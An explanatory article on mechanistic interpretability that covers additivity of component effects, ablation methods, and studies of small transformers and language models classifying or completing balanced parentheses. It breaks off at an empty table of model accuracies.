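# How competing mechanisms interfere inside small transformers, and when their effects fail to add up

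## What it means for mechanisms to add up or to interact

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, takes in text and scores every possible next piece of text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, often find several mechanisms for one task in the same transformer. A mechanism here is a computation that pushes the model towards some answer. Sound mechanisms favour the correct answer across many kinds of input, while faulty ones favour it only on a narrow range or not at all. The model's output depends on how these mechanisms combine.

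Sometimes each mechanism only raises or lowers the scores of certain answers, and the model gives the answer with the highest total. A sound mechanism can then be outweighed by larger opposing contributions, even though it works exactly as it would without them. In other cases, one mechanism changes what another computes, so a sound mechanism works badly while a faulty one is present. Both are forms of interference, and nobody can tell them apart from the wrong answer alone. Balanced parentheses make a good test case because the right answer is never in doubt. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) reported that faulty mechanisms overshadowed sound ones on this task in seven language models.

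### Tokens, the residual stream and the margin

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words, or short runs of punctuation. In the models that Rai and colleagues studied, runs of one, two, three and four closing parentheses each have their own token. To complete `print(str(str(123` correctly, the model therefore has to score `)))` above `)`, `))` and `))))`.

The model first turns each token into a vector called its embedding. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps at each token position. The stream then passes through a series of layers, whose components are attention heads and feed-forward neurons. Each component reads the stream, computes a result and adds it back. Components can't overwrite the stream, so they can erase earlier material only by adding its negative.

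An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query vector at the current position, and a key and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. A function called softmax turns the matches between the query and each key into positive weights that sum to one, which form the attention pattern. The head's output is the weighted average of the values, multiplied by an output matrix. A feed-forward neuron works within a single position. It measures how strongly the stream points in a certain direction and passes that measurement through a curved activation function such as GeLU. It then multiplies a fixed vector $v$ by the result, $m$, and adds the product to the stream.

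After the last layer, the residual vector at the final position is therefore a plain sum:

$$r = e + \sum_{\text{heads } j} a_j + \sum_{\text{neurons } i} m_i v_i$$

Here $e$ is the embedding, $a_j$ is the output of head $j$, and constant bias terms are left out. For each token $t$ in the vocabulary, the model takes the dot product of the normalised $r$ with a vector $u_t$. This gives the token's logit, its score before conversion to probabilities. The margin is the correct token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. If the margin is negative, a model that always picks its top token makes an error.

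*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out this additive picture for attention-only transformers with at most two layers. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) extends it to factual recall in full language models, mainly Pythia-2.8b. In these models, several mechanisms each raise the correct answer's logit, and the sum of their effects is more reliable than any one of them.

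### Removing a component

To find out what a component does, researchers remove its output and see how the model's answer changes. This is ablation. Something has to take the place of the output, and the choice matters. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write $\mathcal{M}_A(x, a)$ for the model's output on input $x$ when the value $a$ replaces component $A$'s own output $A(x)$. In that notation:

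- Zero ablation sets $a = 0$.
- Mean ablation sets $a$ to the average of $A$'s output over the inputs of the task.
- Resample ablation sets $a = A(x')$, where $x'$ is another input drawn at random.

Counterfactual ablation, a common related method, takes $x'$ from a prompt that matches $x$ except in the detail under study, such as having two open parentheses instead of three. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) generally recommend matched prompts because they isolate one difference and tend to keep the model's internal values closer to normal, but warn that the method then finds only the components that deal with that difference.

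Ablating a component removes the information it carried about the input and may also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. For example, if a head's output on a prompt with three open parentheses is replaced with its output on a prompt with two, the model loses the information that three are open and also receives a signal that two are. To measure the effect of spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage and compared it with the usual choices, in GPT-2 small on sentences where the model must supply the right one of two names. For the median component, the least possible damage was 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resample ablation. By their reasoning, the rest is spoofing, so most of the damage the standard methods measured did not come from losing the component's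 information.

A component's effect is always relative to what replaces it. A head that subtracts 0.8 from the margin on every input has an effect of 0.8 under zero ablation and none under mean ablation. Anyone who claims that effects add therefore has to say which kind of ablation they mean.

### Three claims that share the name additivity

Three separate claims about transformers go by the name of additivity:

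- Additive logits: the final logits are a sum of direct contributions, one from each component.
- Additive ablation effects: ablating a set of components changes the margin by the sum of the changes from ablating each member alone.
- Additive circuits: two circuits run together do what each does alone, a circuit being a subset of components and connections that someone has proposed as the explanation of a behaviour.

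Additive logits come almost for free from the architecture. The one obstacle is the final normalisation, usually LayerNorm:

$$N(r) = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $r$, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants. The only nonlinear step is the division by $\sigma$, which depends on all of $r$. If we fix $\sigma$ at its value in the run being studied, each component's direct contribution is its own output, centred, scaled and multiplied by $u_t$, and these contributions plus a constant from $\beta$ add up exactly to the logit. Since $\sigma$ is one positive number shared by all the terms, it doesn't affect which components favour the correct token in that run, or the relative sizes of their contributions.

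Normalisation affects predictions about what happens when a component is removed. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this on the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. They subtracted each head's output from the final residual vector, let the normalisation scale $\sigma$ adjust, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct contribution when $\sigma$ was held fixed. The two differed by 49% of the average effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). They then fine-tuned the model to run with a constant in place of $\sigma$, and the difference fell to zero.

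A toy case shows where the gap comes from. Suppose the residual vector is (3, 4) and normalisation divides it by its length, 5. A token's logit is the first coordinate of the result, 0.6. A component that wrote (0, 4) contributes nothing directly to that logit, but removing it leaves (3, 0), which has length 3, and the logit rises to 1.0. "Confidence neurons" in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium behave much like this. They write large vectors that move all the logits about equally, so they barely affect the ranking of tokens directly, yet Baroni and colleagues found that ablating any of the top three raised the model's prediction error. The effect disappeared in the version without LayerNorm.

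### Why additive logits do not make ablation effects add

Setting a head's output to zero removes its term from the final sum that produces the logits. It also removes the term from the residual stream at that head's layer, which changes what every later component that uses the term computes. Rescaling the term only in the final sum leaves the residual stream unchanged. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both operations and treats them separately because of this difference.

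Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, put the gap into an equation. Let $y$ be the difference between two tokens' logits and $s_i$ the amount that head $i$ writes in the direction of that difference. After ablating a set of heads $H$,

$$y_{\text{ablated}} = y - \sum_{i \in H} s_i + \xi_H$$

The term $\xi_H$ contains everything that the sum misses, including the change in the final normalisation and the responses of later components. The equation is true by definition, but it is a further assumption that $\xi_H$ is small, and as they put it, this is "not a consequence of residual-stream additivity". So when they searched for influential heads in the model Pythia-410M, they ablated each candidate set as a whole instead of relying on totals of individual scores.

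Ablation effects can fail to add up even when every component responds linearly. Suppose head A directly adds 1.0 to the margin, and a later head B adds 1.2, of which 0.7 comes from the embedding and 0.5 from A's output. The margin is 2.2. Ablating A lowers it by 1.5, which is A's direct 1.0 plus the 0.5 that B gets from A. Ablating B lowers it by 1.2. These effects sum to 2.7, but ablating both heads lowers the margin by only 2.2, because both single ablations remove the same 0.5 that passes through A and then B.

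The model's nonlinear parts, most importantly attention, make effects even harder to add up. Elhage and colleagues observed that holding the recorded attention patterns of an attention-only model fixed makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens. In an ordinary run the patterns can change, and an earlier head can affect a later one through its queries, keys or values. Changing the values alters the information the later head moves, while changing the queries or keys alters which positions it attends to, and no sum of separate head outputs can reproduce that second effect. Their main example was the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer to mark each position with the preceding token. Ablating the earlier head makes the induction head copy from the wrong place, which can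 remove nearly all of the induction head's contribution even if the earlier head's own direct contribution is slight.

Feed-forward neurons have something close to a threshold. A simplified neuron might output the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and zero otherwise. If two heads each supply 0.7, the neuron outputs 0.4. Ablating either head or both reduces the output to zero, so the two individual effects sum to 0.8, but the joint effect is 0.4.

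Normalisation also makes components interact. A LayerNorm sits in front of every attention and feed-forward block, so each component influences the scale at which nearly all later ones read the stream. But it is probably not the main source of interaction. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which predicts the effect of swapping internal values by linear extrapolation from the model's current state. Removing LayerNorm did not make these predictions more accurate (average improvement −0.026, standard deviation 0.082 across layers), which suggests that the other nonlinearities matter more.

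In Heimersheim and Nanda's experience, most effects of swapping activations are roughly linear and additive when measured in logits. There are clear exceptions. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated five induction heads, then the rest of a larger group that contained them, then the whole group. In the four models where the five heads mattered on their own, the effects of ablating the two parts summed to well over the effect of ablating the whole group. Paths that run through both parts would produce such an excess, as would a benefit that is mostly lost when either part is ablated. In video transformers, *Beyond Head Importance* (2026) found that rankings of single heads could not fully predict the damage from ablating heads in groups.

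### When two circuits run together

Additive circuits differ from additive ablation effects because the two are measured with different parts of the model running. A researcher measures an ablation effect by removing a few components and leaving the rest running, but runs a circuit alone by ablating everything outside it. If two circuits with no shared components made up the whole model, both kinds of additivity would reduce to the same equation. But any real model has a large remainder outside the two circuits, which may supply inputs that both need or compensate when one of them fails, so a result obtained with the remainder running need not hold once it is ablated.

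Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements in which the combined effect of two parts, A and B, differs from the sum of their separate effects. In an AND arrangement, the output requires both parts, so neither produces it alone. In an OR arrangement, either part is enough, so adding the second changes nothing. Ablating one part therefore destroys the output of an AND arrangement but leaves the output of an OR arrangement unchanged.

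Backup heads in trained models act something like an OR, contributing little until another head fails. They usually compensate only partially. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which they made up about 0.7 of the lost contribution, so ablating a component that directly contributes X to the logit in the intact model would lower the logit by only about 0.3X.

### Outweighing in numbers

Suppose a model has to close three parentheses and four heads matter. One sound head adds 2.0 to the margin, and three faulty heads subtract 0.8 each. No head reads another's output, the normalisation scale stays fixed, ablating a head sets its output to zero, and the strongest rival is always the same token. The margin is 2.0 − 2.4 = −0.4, so the model answers wrongly. The table lists the effects of various changes, with probabilities computed over only the correct token and one rival.

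| Change to the model | Margin | Answer | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.4 | wrong | 40% |
| Sound head scaled by 1.3 | +0.2 | right | 55% |
| One faulty head ablated | +0.4 | right | 60% |
| Two faulty heads ablated | +1.2 | right | 77% |
| All three faulty heads ablated | +2.0 | right | 88% |

Measured in margins, the effects add exactly, with a total of 0.8 for one faulty head, 1.6 for two, and 2.4 for three. The sound head worked properly throughout. The model erred because the faulty heads outweighed it, which can happen without the heads interacting.

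The effects do not add when measured by accuracy. Ablating either of two faulty heads corrects the model's answer, a gain of one correct answer. If these gains added, ablating both heads would gain two correct answers on a single question, which is impossible. The actual gain is one, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the heads interact. A weaker sound head would make the combined effect look larger than the sum instead. If the sound head added only 1.2, the margin would start at −1.2. Ablating one faulty head would raise it to −0.4, which is still wrong, and ablating two would raise it to +0.4. Neither ablation alone would change accuracy, but the two together would correct the answer. The faulty heads are the same in both cases, and the results differ only because the margin starts further below zero in the second.

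The same thing happens in models that answer correctly. Chughtai and colleagues illustrate their additive picture with an imaginary model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant adds 1.5 to "false". For the number 12, "true" wins by 0.5. If either circuit is removed, "true" loses by 0.5, and if both are removed, it loses by 1.5. The model's answers follow an AND rule, even though the model only adds the contributions to each logit.

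Probabilities also distort effects, though less than accuracy does. In the table, one ablation changes the probability by about 20 percentage points, and two together change it by 37. The distortion is larger elsewhere on the curve. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They prefer differences between logits for this reason.

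Even on the margin, effects can fail to add up, because the margin compares the correct token with its strongest rival, and an ablation can change which rival that is. This is why the example held the rival fixed. Suppose the correct token scores 3.0 and two rivals score 3.4 and 3.2, so the margin is −0.4. One head adds 1.0 to the stronger rival and another adds 1.0 to the weaker. Ablating only the first head moves the margin to −0.2, because the other rival becomes the strongest. Ablating only the second leaves it at −0.4. Ablating both moves it to +0.6, a gain of 1.0, although the separate gains sum to only 0.2. The effects on the difference between the correct token and either fixed rival add exactly.

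Heads can interact even when the intact model's direct contributions are the same as they would be without an interaction. Suppose one of the faulty heads sits in an early layer and, besides subtracting its 0.8, draws part of the sound head's attention to the wrong place, reducing the sound head's contribution from 2.8 to 2.0. In the intact model, every direct contribution and the margin of −0.4 are the same as without the interaction. But when the early head is ablated, the sound head's contribution rises to 2.8 and the margin to +1.2. If the early head had only subtracted its 0.8, the margin would have risen to +0.4.

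A test for additivity detects this with some pairs of heads but not others. Ablating the early head and another faulty head together raises the margin by 2.4, the sum of their separate effects (1.6 and 0.8). Ablating the early head and the sound head together lowers the margin by 1.2, although their separate effects, a gain of 1.6 and a loss of 2.0, add up to a fall of only 0.4.

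## Training a small model whose rival rules can be told apart

In the four-head example, one head was sound and three were faulty by assumption. In a trained network, researchers have to find out which rule a mechanism follows before they can call it sound or faulty. Pretrained language models also make bracket errors, but nobody can say exactly which rules their vast training text supports. Small transformers trained only on bracket strings are easier to study, because researchers can choose training strings that fit two different rules and then test the models on strings where the rules give different answers.

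### When a string is balanced

Write $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ for the number of opening and closing parentheses among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. The string is balanced if it meets two conditions:

- Equal counts: $o(n) = c(n)$.
- No early closing: $o(j) \geq c(j)$ for every $j$ from 1 to $n$.

The difference $o(j) - c(j)$ is the running balance, the number of parentheses still open after $j$ symbols. It drops below zero when a closing parenthesis has nothing to close.

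A counting rule checks only the first condition, while a nesting rule checks both. Of the 16 possible strings of four symbols, six have equal counts. Only two of those six, `(())` and `()()`, are nested, so the rules disagree on the other four. The rules disagree on a larger share of equal-count strings as the strings get longer. At 20 symbols, only one in 11 equal-count strings is nested.

The table also includes a cruder rule that depends only on the first symbol, because some trained models behave as if they followed it.

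| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | balanced | balanced | balanced |
| `((()` | unbalanced | unbalanced | balanced |
| `)))(` | unbalanced | unbalanced | unbalanced |
| `())(` | balanced | unbalanced | balanced |
| `)(()` | balanced | unbalanced | unbalanced |

### How two layers can check both conditions

Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, explain how to set a transformer's weights by hand so that it checks both conditions. It needs two layers and works as follows:

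1. The embedding writes $+1$ for each opening parenthesis and $-1$ for each closing one.
2. A first-layer head attends equally to the current position and all earlier ones. Its output at position $i$ is the average of those values, $B_i/i$, where $B_i$ is the running balance.
3. A feed-forward neuron computes $E_i = \max(0, -B_i/i)$, which is above zero only where the running balance is negative.
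4. A second-layer head averages these error signals, giving $t_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_i$ at the last position.

The string is balanced exactly when $B_n/n = 0$ and $t_n = 0$. For `())(`, the values are:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` |
| Running balance $B_i$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Head output $B_i/i$ | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
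| Error signal $E_i$ | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Average error $t_i$ | 0 | 0 | 1/9 | 1/12 |

The final balance is zero, so the string passes the count check, but its average error of 1/12 shows that it violated the other condition before the end.

The counting rule needs only the first layer, but the nesting rule also needs the second, because a head can gather violations only after an earlier layer has marked them. Yang and colleagues cite a proof that no one-layer transformer of fixed size can recognise balanced strings of every length. This suggests that depth will matter, though it doesn't rule out a one-layer solution for strings of up to 40 symbols.

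For simplicity, the construction leaves out LayerNorm and uses a form of attention that divides all its weight equally among the best-matching positions. Its error signal, $t_n$, can also be very small. If the balance dips below zero only once, near the end of a 40-symbol string, $t_n$ is roughly 1/1,600. The count signal $B_n/n$ is never smaller than 1/40 when the counts differ, so the counting rule may well be easier to learn.

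A construction proves only that suitable weights exist. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared the results of training transformers on a range of tasks with the predictions of seven theories of what transformers can do. Predictions that a task would be hard were much more accurate than predictions that it would be easy. The researchers point out that "easy" predictions tend to come from handmade constructions like this one, which training may not find.

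### Training data that fit both rules

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings as balanced or unbalanced. The models had one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer, and between 53,000 and 153,000 parameters. Li and colleagues used either no weight decay or one of two strengths of it. Weight decay shrinks weights during training unless they help reduce the error. They trained each of the 18 combinations of layers, heads and weight decay 15 times, with five sets of initial weights and three orderings of the data. Each position could attend only to itself and earlier positions, and the model gave its answer at a marker after the last symbol.

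The training set held 200,000 distinct strings of 2 to 40 symbols, and each model went through it five times. Half the strings were balanced. The other half had unequal counts, so they failed both the counting rule and the nesting rule. Either rule therefore gave the right label for every training string. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind.

The test used 1,000 unfamiliar strings, all with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but none properly nested. On these strings, a mechanism that compares counts pushes towards "balanced", while one that detects early closing pushes towards "unbalanced". The right answer is always "unbalanced", so a model that follows the counting rule scores 0% and one that follows the nesting rule scores 100%.

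A model can't succeed in training by detecting early closing alone, because strings like `((()` never close anything early but are still unbalanced. Every successful model must therefore detect unequal counts, and a model that follows the nesting rule must also detect early closing. A wrong answer on an unfamiliar string could mean that the mechanism for detecting early closing is missing, or that it is present but outweighed.

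### Three clusters of models

Li and colleagues mapped the models by their outputs on the unfamiliar strings and found three clusters. One followed the counting rule, another came close to the nesting rule, and a small third one followed the first-symbol rule. Depth had a large effect on which rule a model followed:

| Layers | Models | Scored exactly 0% | Scored 90% or more | Followed the first-symbol rule |
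|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 | 18 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 | 0 |

Models in the first-symbol cluster scored about 55%. Half of all strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses start with a closing one, and none of those are nested. So removing the nested strings leaves fewer that start with an opening parenthesis than with a closing one. At 20 symbols, exactly 55% of the remaining strings start with a closing parenthesis, and the first-symbol rule classifies only those correctly, which explains the score.

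Li and colleagues see the clusters as evidence that a model either follows a rule or doesn't, with little in between. The one-layer models fit that view well, but the deeper models fit it less well, since 158 of the 270 models fall outside the table's three groups and only three models scored 100%. Three-layer models varied especially widely.

Weight decay made one-layer and three-layer models more likely to follow the counting rule, but two-layer models more likely to follow the nesting rule. The number of heads made no significant difference. Chance had a large effect, and in the most extreme cases, changing only the initial weights or only the order of the data moved a model's score on unfamiliar strings by more than 90 percentage points.

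The training data can also tip the balance between the rules, even when both still fit perfectly. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, worked from a theory of Bayesian learning in which each solution has a local learning coefficient, $\lambda$. The coefficient is low if many small changes to the weights leave the training error almost unchanged. For two solutions A and B with equal error on $n$ training examples, the theory gives approximately

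$$\log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \approx (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\log n$$

so learning should favour the solution with the lower coefficient. Wang and Murfet estimated how each training string affects the coefficients of the counting and nesting solutions. The most influential strings were almost nested or almost equal in their counts. When they changed the training distribution accordingly and retrained, the proportion of models that learned each rule shifted. The theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, and they acknowledge that its application to ordinary training is still a hypothesis.

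### A leftover first-symbol circuit

The 18 first-symbol models are puzzling because something other than the first-symbol rule must decide their answers on familiar strings. The rule gets every balanced string right but only about half of the unbalanced ones, so it would be about 75% accurate, whereas all 18 models reached at least 99%.

Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule comes from a vestigial circuit, one that a model needs early in training but not later. They hypothesize that the model learns to suppress this circuit only on familiar strings, so the circuit controls the output on unfamiliar ones.

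Weight decay provides one piece of evidence. All 18 models were among the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, and all 60 one-layer models trained with it followed the counting rule. We would expect this if weight decay removes circuits that no longer reduce the training error. But weight decay acts on every weight, and it also changed which rule the deeper models learned. We would see the same pattern if weight decay kept the circuit from forming.

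The other evidence comes from the course of training. One-layer models without weight decay that ended up with the counting rule often spent some time at about 55% on unfamiliar strings. Li and colleagues could examine individual answers only at five saved checkpoints, where one-layer models that scored between 54% and 56% almost always answered according to the first symbol. Between checkpoints they had only the score, which is weak evidence because two-layer and three-layer models also passed through this range and showed no first-symbol rule at their checkpoints.

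These phases occurred when the models already classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. They show that a first-symbol rule can determine how a model classifies unfamiliar strings while something else handles familiar ones. The word "vestigial" implies that the rule was once useful on familiar strings, which these phases do not establish. Li and colleagues did not locate or ablate the circuit.

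The word "suppress" also goes further than the evidence does. A plain sum of two contributions could produce the same answers. Suppose a model computes

$$S = 1 - 2\,|d| + 1.5f$$

where $d$ is the final running balance and $f$ is $+1$ if the string starts with an opening parenthesis and $-1$ if it starts with a closing one. The model answers "balanced" when $S$ is above zero.

| String | Kind | Count term | First-symbol term | $S$ | Answer |
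|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | familiar | 0 | +1.5 | 2.5 | balanced |
| `((()` | familiar | −4 | +1.5 | −1.5 | unbalanced |
| `)))(` | familiar | −4 | −1.5 | −4.5 | unbalanced |
| `())(` | unfamiliar | 0 | +1.5 | 2.5 | balanced |
| `)(()` | unfamiliar | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | unbalanced |

This model classifies every familiar string correctly and follows the first-symbol rule on every unfamiliar one, although the first-symbol term never changes size. The count term outweighs it when the counts differ and is zero when they are equal, so the first-symbol term then determines the output. To distinguish this from real suppression, a researcher would have to find the components that respond to the first symbol and check whether their contribution shrinks on familiar strings. In a one-layer model, the heads run in parallel and don't receive one another's outputs, so any suppression would have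 to happen in the feed-forward neurons or the normalisation.

The leftover first-symbol rule is also partly useful. A string that starts with a closing parenthesis can never be balanced, so the rule is a partial check for early closing. It raised the models' scores on unfamiliar strings from 0% to about 55%.

### A first-symbol check in an earlier classifier

In 2022, researchers found that checking the first symbol helped a different bracket classifier. Their model had three layers with two heads each, and each position could attend to both earlier and later positions. It classified 99.99% of random strings correctly. The researchers proposed that one first-layer head computes the share of opening parentheses between each position and the end of the string. Two later heads would use this to compare the numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and a third would scan from right to left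 for violations of the other condition for balance.

They tested this account with causal scrubbing. The method starts from a claim about what information each part of the model carries. It then replaces each part's output with its output on another string for which that information is the same. Parts that supposedly don't matter get their outputs from random strings. If the account is right, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, should barely rise. The researchers scored each account on a scale where 0% means the loss rose as high as it does with shuffled labels, and 100% means it didn't rise.

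An explanation in which the two counting heads only compare counts scored 88%. Adding a check by these heads for an opening parenthesis at the start of the string raised the score to 93% and cut the loss on balanced strings from 1.31 to 0.65. So a trained classifier can combine a first-symbol check with a count comparison on the kind of strings it handles well. This doesn't confirm that Li and colleagues' one-layer models do the same, because the classifier had a different architecture and its training data included deliberately difficult strings.

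The percentages make these accounts look better than they are. The most detailed one scored 72%, which means a loss of about 1.2. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would do better, with a loss of about 0.57. The 93% account does better than this baseline, with a loss of about 0.3.

The errors in two halves of the researchers' account were roughly additive. Scrubbing the detailed account of the counting heads alone gave a loss of 0.56, scrubbing that of the violation head alone gave about 0.69, and scrubbing both gave about 1.2. This suggests that the two halves are fairly separate, but some early evidence indicated that another head detects violations and passes them to one of the counting heads, a path that the account had treated as irrelevant.

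### Heads that track violations

Li and colleagues next asked whether a model's attention patterns on familiar strings predicted which rule it would follow on unfamiliar ones. They measured each head's attention from the end marker, where the model gives its answer, to every symbol in the string. A violation is a position where the running balance is below zero. They called a head hierarchical if, on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions, a single threshold separated its attention to the two groups.

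Nearly all of these heads were of two types. Violation-detecting heads consistently attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads attend more to violations when the last symbol is itself a violation, and more to the other positions when it isn't.

On `()))`, the running balance is 1, 0, −1, −2. The last two positions are violations, and both types of head attend more to them. On `())(`, the balance is 1, 0, −1, 0, so only position 3 is a violation. A violation-detecting head attends more to that position, while a sign-matching head attends more to the other three because the string ends with a balance of zero. Every unfamiliar string ends with a balance of zero, so a head that still matches signs attends less to the violations in all of them.

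Sign-matching heads were far more common than violation-detecting heads. Of the models with hierarchical heads on familiar strings, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type and 8% had both. No hierarchical head appeared in the first layer of any model. This fits the hand-built construction, where the first layer has to compute the running balance before a later head can use it.

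Among the 180 models with two or three layers, having such a head was a strong sign of nested behaviour. Of the models with one, 96% classified more than half of the unfamiliar strings correctly. But only 68% of the models that did this well had such a head. The rest may work more like the construction, whose heads attend equally to everything and so show no distinctive pattern.

Depth and weight decay also predict which rule a model learns, so Li and colleagues checked whether the heads added any predictive information. They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a randomly chosen nested model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Guessing would score 0.50. On randomly selected unseen models, the training settings alone scored 0.95 and the presence of a hierarchical head scored 0.85. On models with a combination of depth and weight decay that was not used to fit the predictors,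 the score for the settings fell to 0.54, while the heads still scored 0.73.

### Opposite effects from heads that predict the same rule

To test whether these heads produce nested behaviour, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all the positions available to it. This ablates the attention patterns but leaves the rest of each head's computation in place. A model that worked exactly like the hand-built construction would be unaffected, because its heads already attend this way.

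Models with violation-detecting heads became worse at classifying unfamiliar strings, as we would expect if those heads help carry out the nesting rule, while models with sign-matching heads became better. Both types of head predict nested behaviour about equally well, but the sign-matching heads seem to work against it.

Flattening every head at once could also disrupt other parts of the model, so Li and colleagues repeated the test one head at a time. They also tried replacing each pattern with its average over the unfamiliar strings. Both variants again produced opposite effects, though the effects of single heads were smaller.

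The result holds for heads sorted by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. When Li and colleagues sorted them by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, ablating either type tended to lower accuracy on unfamiliar strings. Part of the reason may be that 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on unfamiliar ones.

Nobody has established why sign-matching heads do harm. The heads became more common with weight decay, so Li and colleagues doubt they are leftovers. They suggest the heads are either a side effect of learning to nest or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings. A sign-matching head might add evidence for "balanced" by drawing on positions that break no rule, and that evidence would compete with the model's check for early closing. The head might also change what later components compute. The ablations measured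 only accuracy, which can't distinguish these two effects.

The opposite effects may also be particular to brackets. Li and colleagues studied 79 six-layer language models that turn English statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, so "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" becomes "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A model that moves the first auxiliary instead would start with "Doesn't". The training sentences fitted both rules. In 59 of the models, at least one early head attended to the main verb's auxiliary, and these models were more likely to form the question correctly. Ablating those heads changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, so the models didn't seem to need this attention pattern.

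### Ablation effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings

Making all attention uniform substantially changed the bracket classifiers' accuracy on unfamiliar strings, but lowered their accuracy on familiar ones by only 0.6% on average. The two effects were only weakly correlated across models ($\rho = 0.24$). A researcher who ablated these heads and tested only familiar strings would probably conclude that the heads hardly matter.

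Li and colleagues suggest that the models contain backup circuits that compensate on familiar strings and become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. Large margins on familiar strings could also produce this result. In a random familiar string of 20 symbols with unequal counts, the counts differ by about four on average. If a model's score for "unbalanced" grows with that difference, an ablation could shift the score considerably without changing the answer. On unfamiliar strings the counts are equal, so the same shift could change the answer. The low correlation could also come partly from using accuracy as the measure, because accuracy on familiar strings varied too little in most models to correlate strongly with anything. Measuring the change in the margin on both kinds of string would help distinguish these explanations.

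### What bracket models encode and what they use

A model can also contain information about nesting that has little effect on its answers. Sharma, Dawes and Raval studied this in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), using models that predict the next symbol instead of classifying whole strings. Their strings used 20 to 40 types of bracket, so to close one correctly, a model had to find the most recent bracket still open and match its type. The models had two layers with one head each. The basic versions were at least 98.2% accurate on pairs of brackets ten or more positions apart.

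Sharma and colleagues looked for three kinds of information:

- the depth, or number of brackets still open;
- the distance between brackets in the tree that the nesting forms;
- the position of the bracket to be closed next.

They trained simple linear predictors (probes) on the residual stream to estimate depth and distance, and read the position directly from the second-layer head. The probes' predictions correlated with the true values at 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. In the main models, the head put at least 98% of its attention on the right bracket.

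The next experiments removed each kind of information. Ablating the direction that encoded depth did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Ablating the two dimensions most closely tied to distance also had no effect, although removing two random dimensions lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Blocking the second-layer head's attention to the right bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 points on the harder versions, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4 points.

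The second-layer head does rely on some information about depth and distance to find its target. When Sharma and colleagues removed eight dimensions found by the probes from the head's queries and keys, its attention to the right bracket fell by 0.78. The probes had read the residual stream after the last layer, where an ablation would come too late to affect where the head attends.

Even the location of the decisive attention step varied between models. One additional training run reached similar accuracy with a different circuit, in which the first-layer head specialised in finding the right bracket. Masking only the second-layer connection would therefore be the wrong test for that model, even though it had the same architecture and learned the same task.

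## Scoring and strengthening components on balanced parentheses

Li and colleagues could tell which rule a bracket classifier followed because they had chosen its training strings. Nobody has that control over existing language models, so Rai and colleagues started from the models' components. They measured what each attention head and feed-forward neuron adds directly to the logits of four tokens, sorted the components by how often this addition favours the correct token, and strengthened the most reliable ones. They presented the study at NeurIPS in 2025 and revised it in June 2026.

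They concluded that the models make errors because many faulty mechanisms outweigh a few sound ones. Their experiments give good evidence that failing models contain useful components, but much weaker evidence about what stops those components from determining the answer.

### Seven models and four sub-tasks

The seven models are GPT-2 in its four sizes, Llama2-7b, Pythia-6.9b and CodeLlama-7b, a version of Llama 2 with further training on code. Each prompt is a comment followed by an unfinished line of Python:

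```
#print the string 123
print(str(str(123
```

Here the correct next token is `)))`. Adding or removing a `str(` changes how many closing parentheses the line needs, which gives four sub-tasks, from one closing parenthesis to four. The sub-tasks stop at four because all the tokenizers in the study split longer runs into several tokens. A model could instead write `))` and then `)`, but Rai and colleagues found that models that don't predict the single token hardly ever finish the line correctly. Each sub-task has 350 training, 150 development and 150 test prompts, and every prompt contains a random number between 100 and 999.

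The models had these accuracies before any change:

| Model | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
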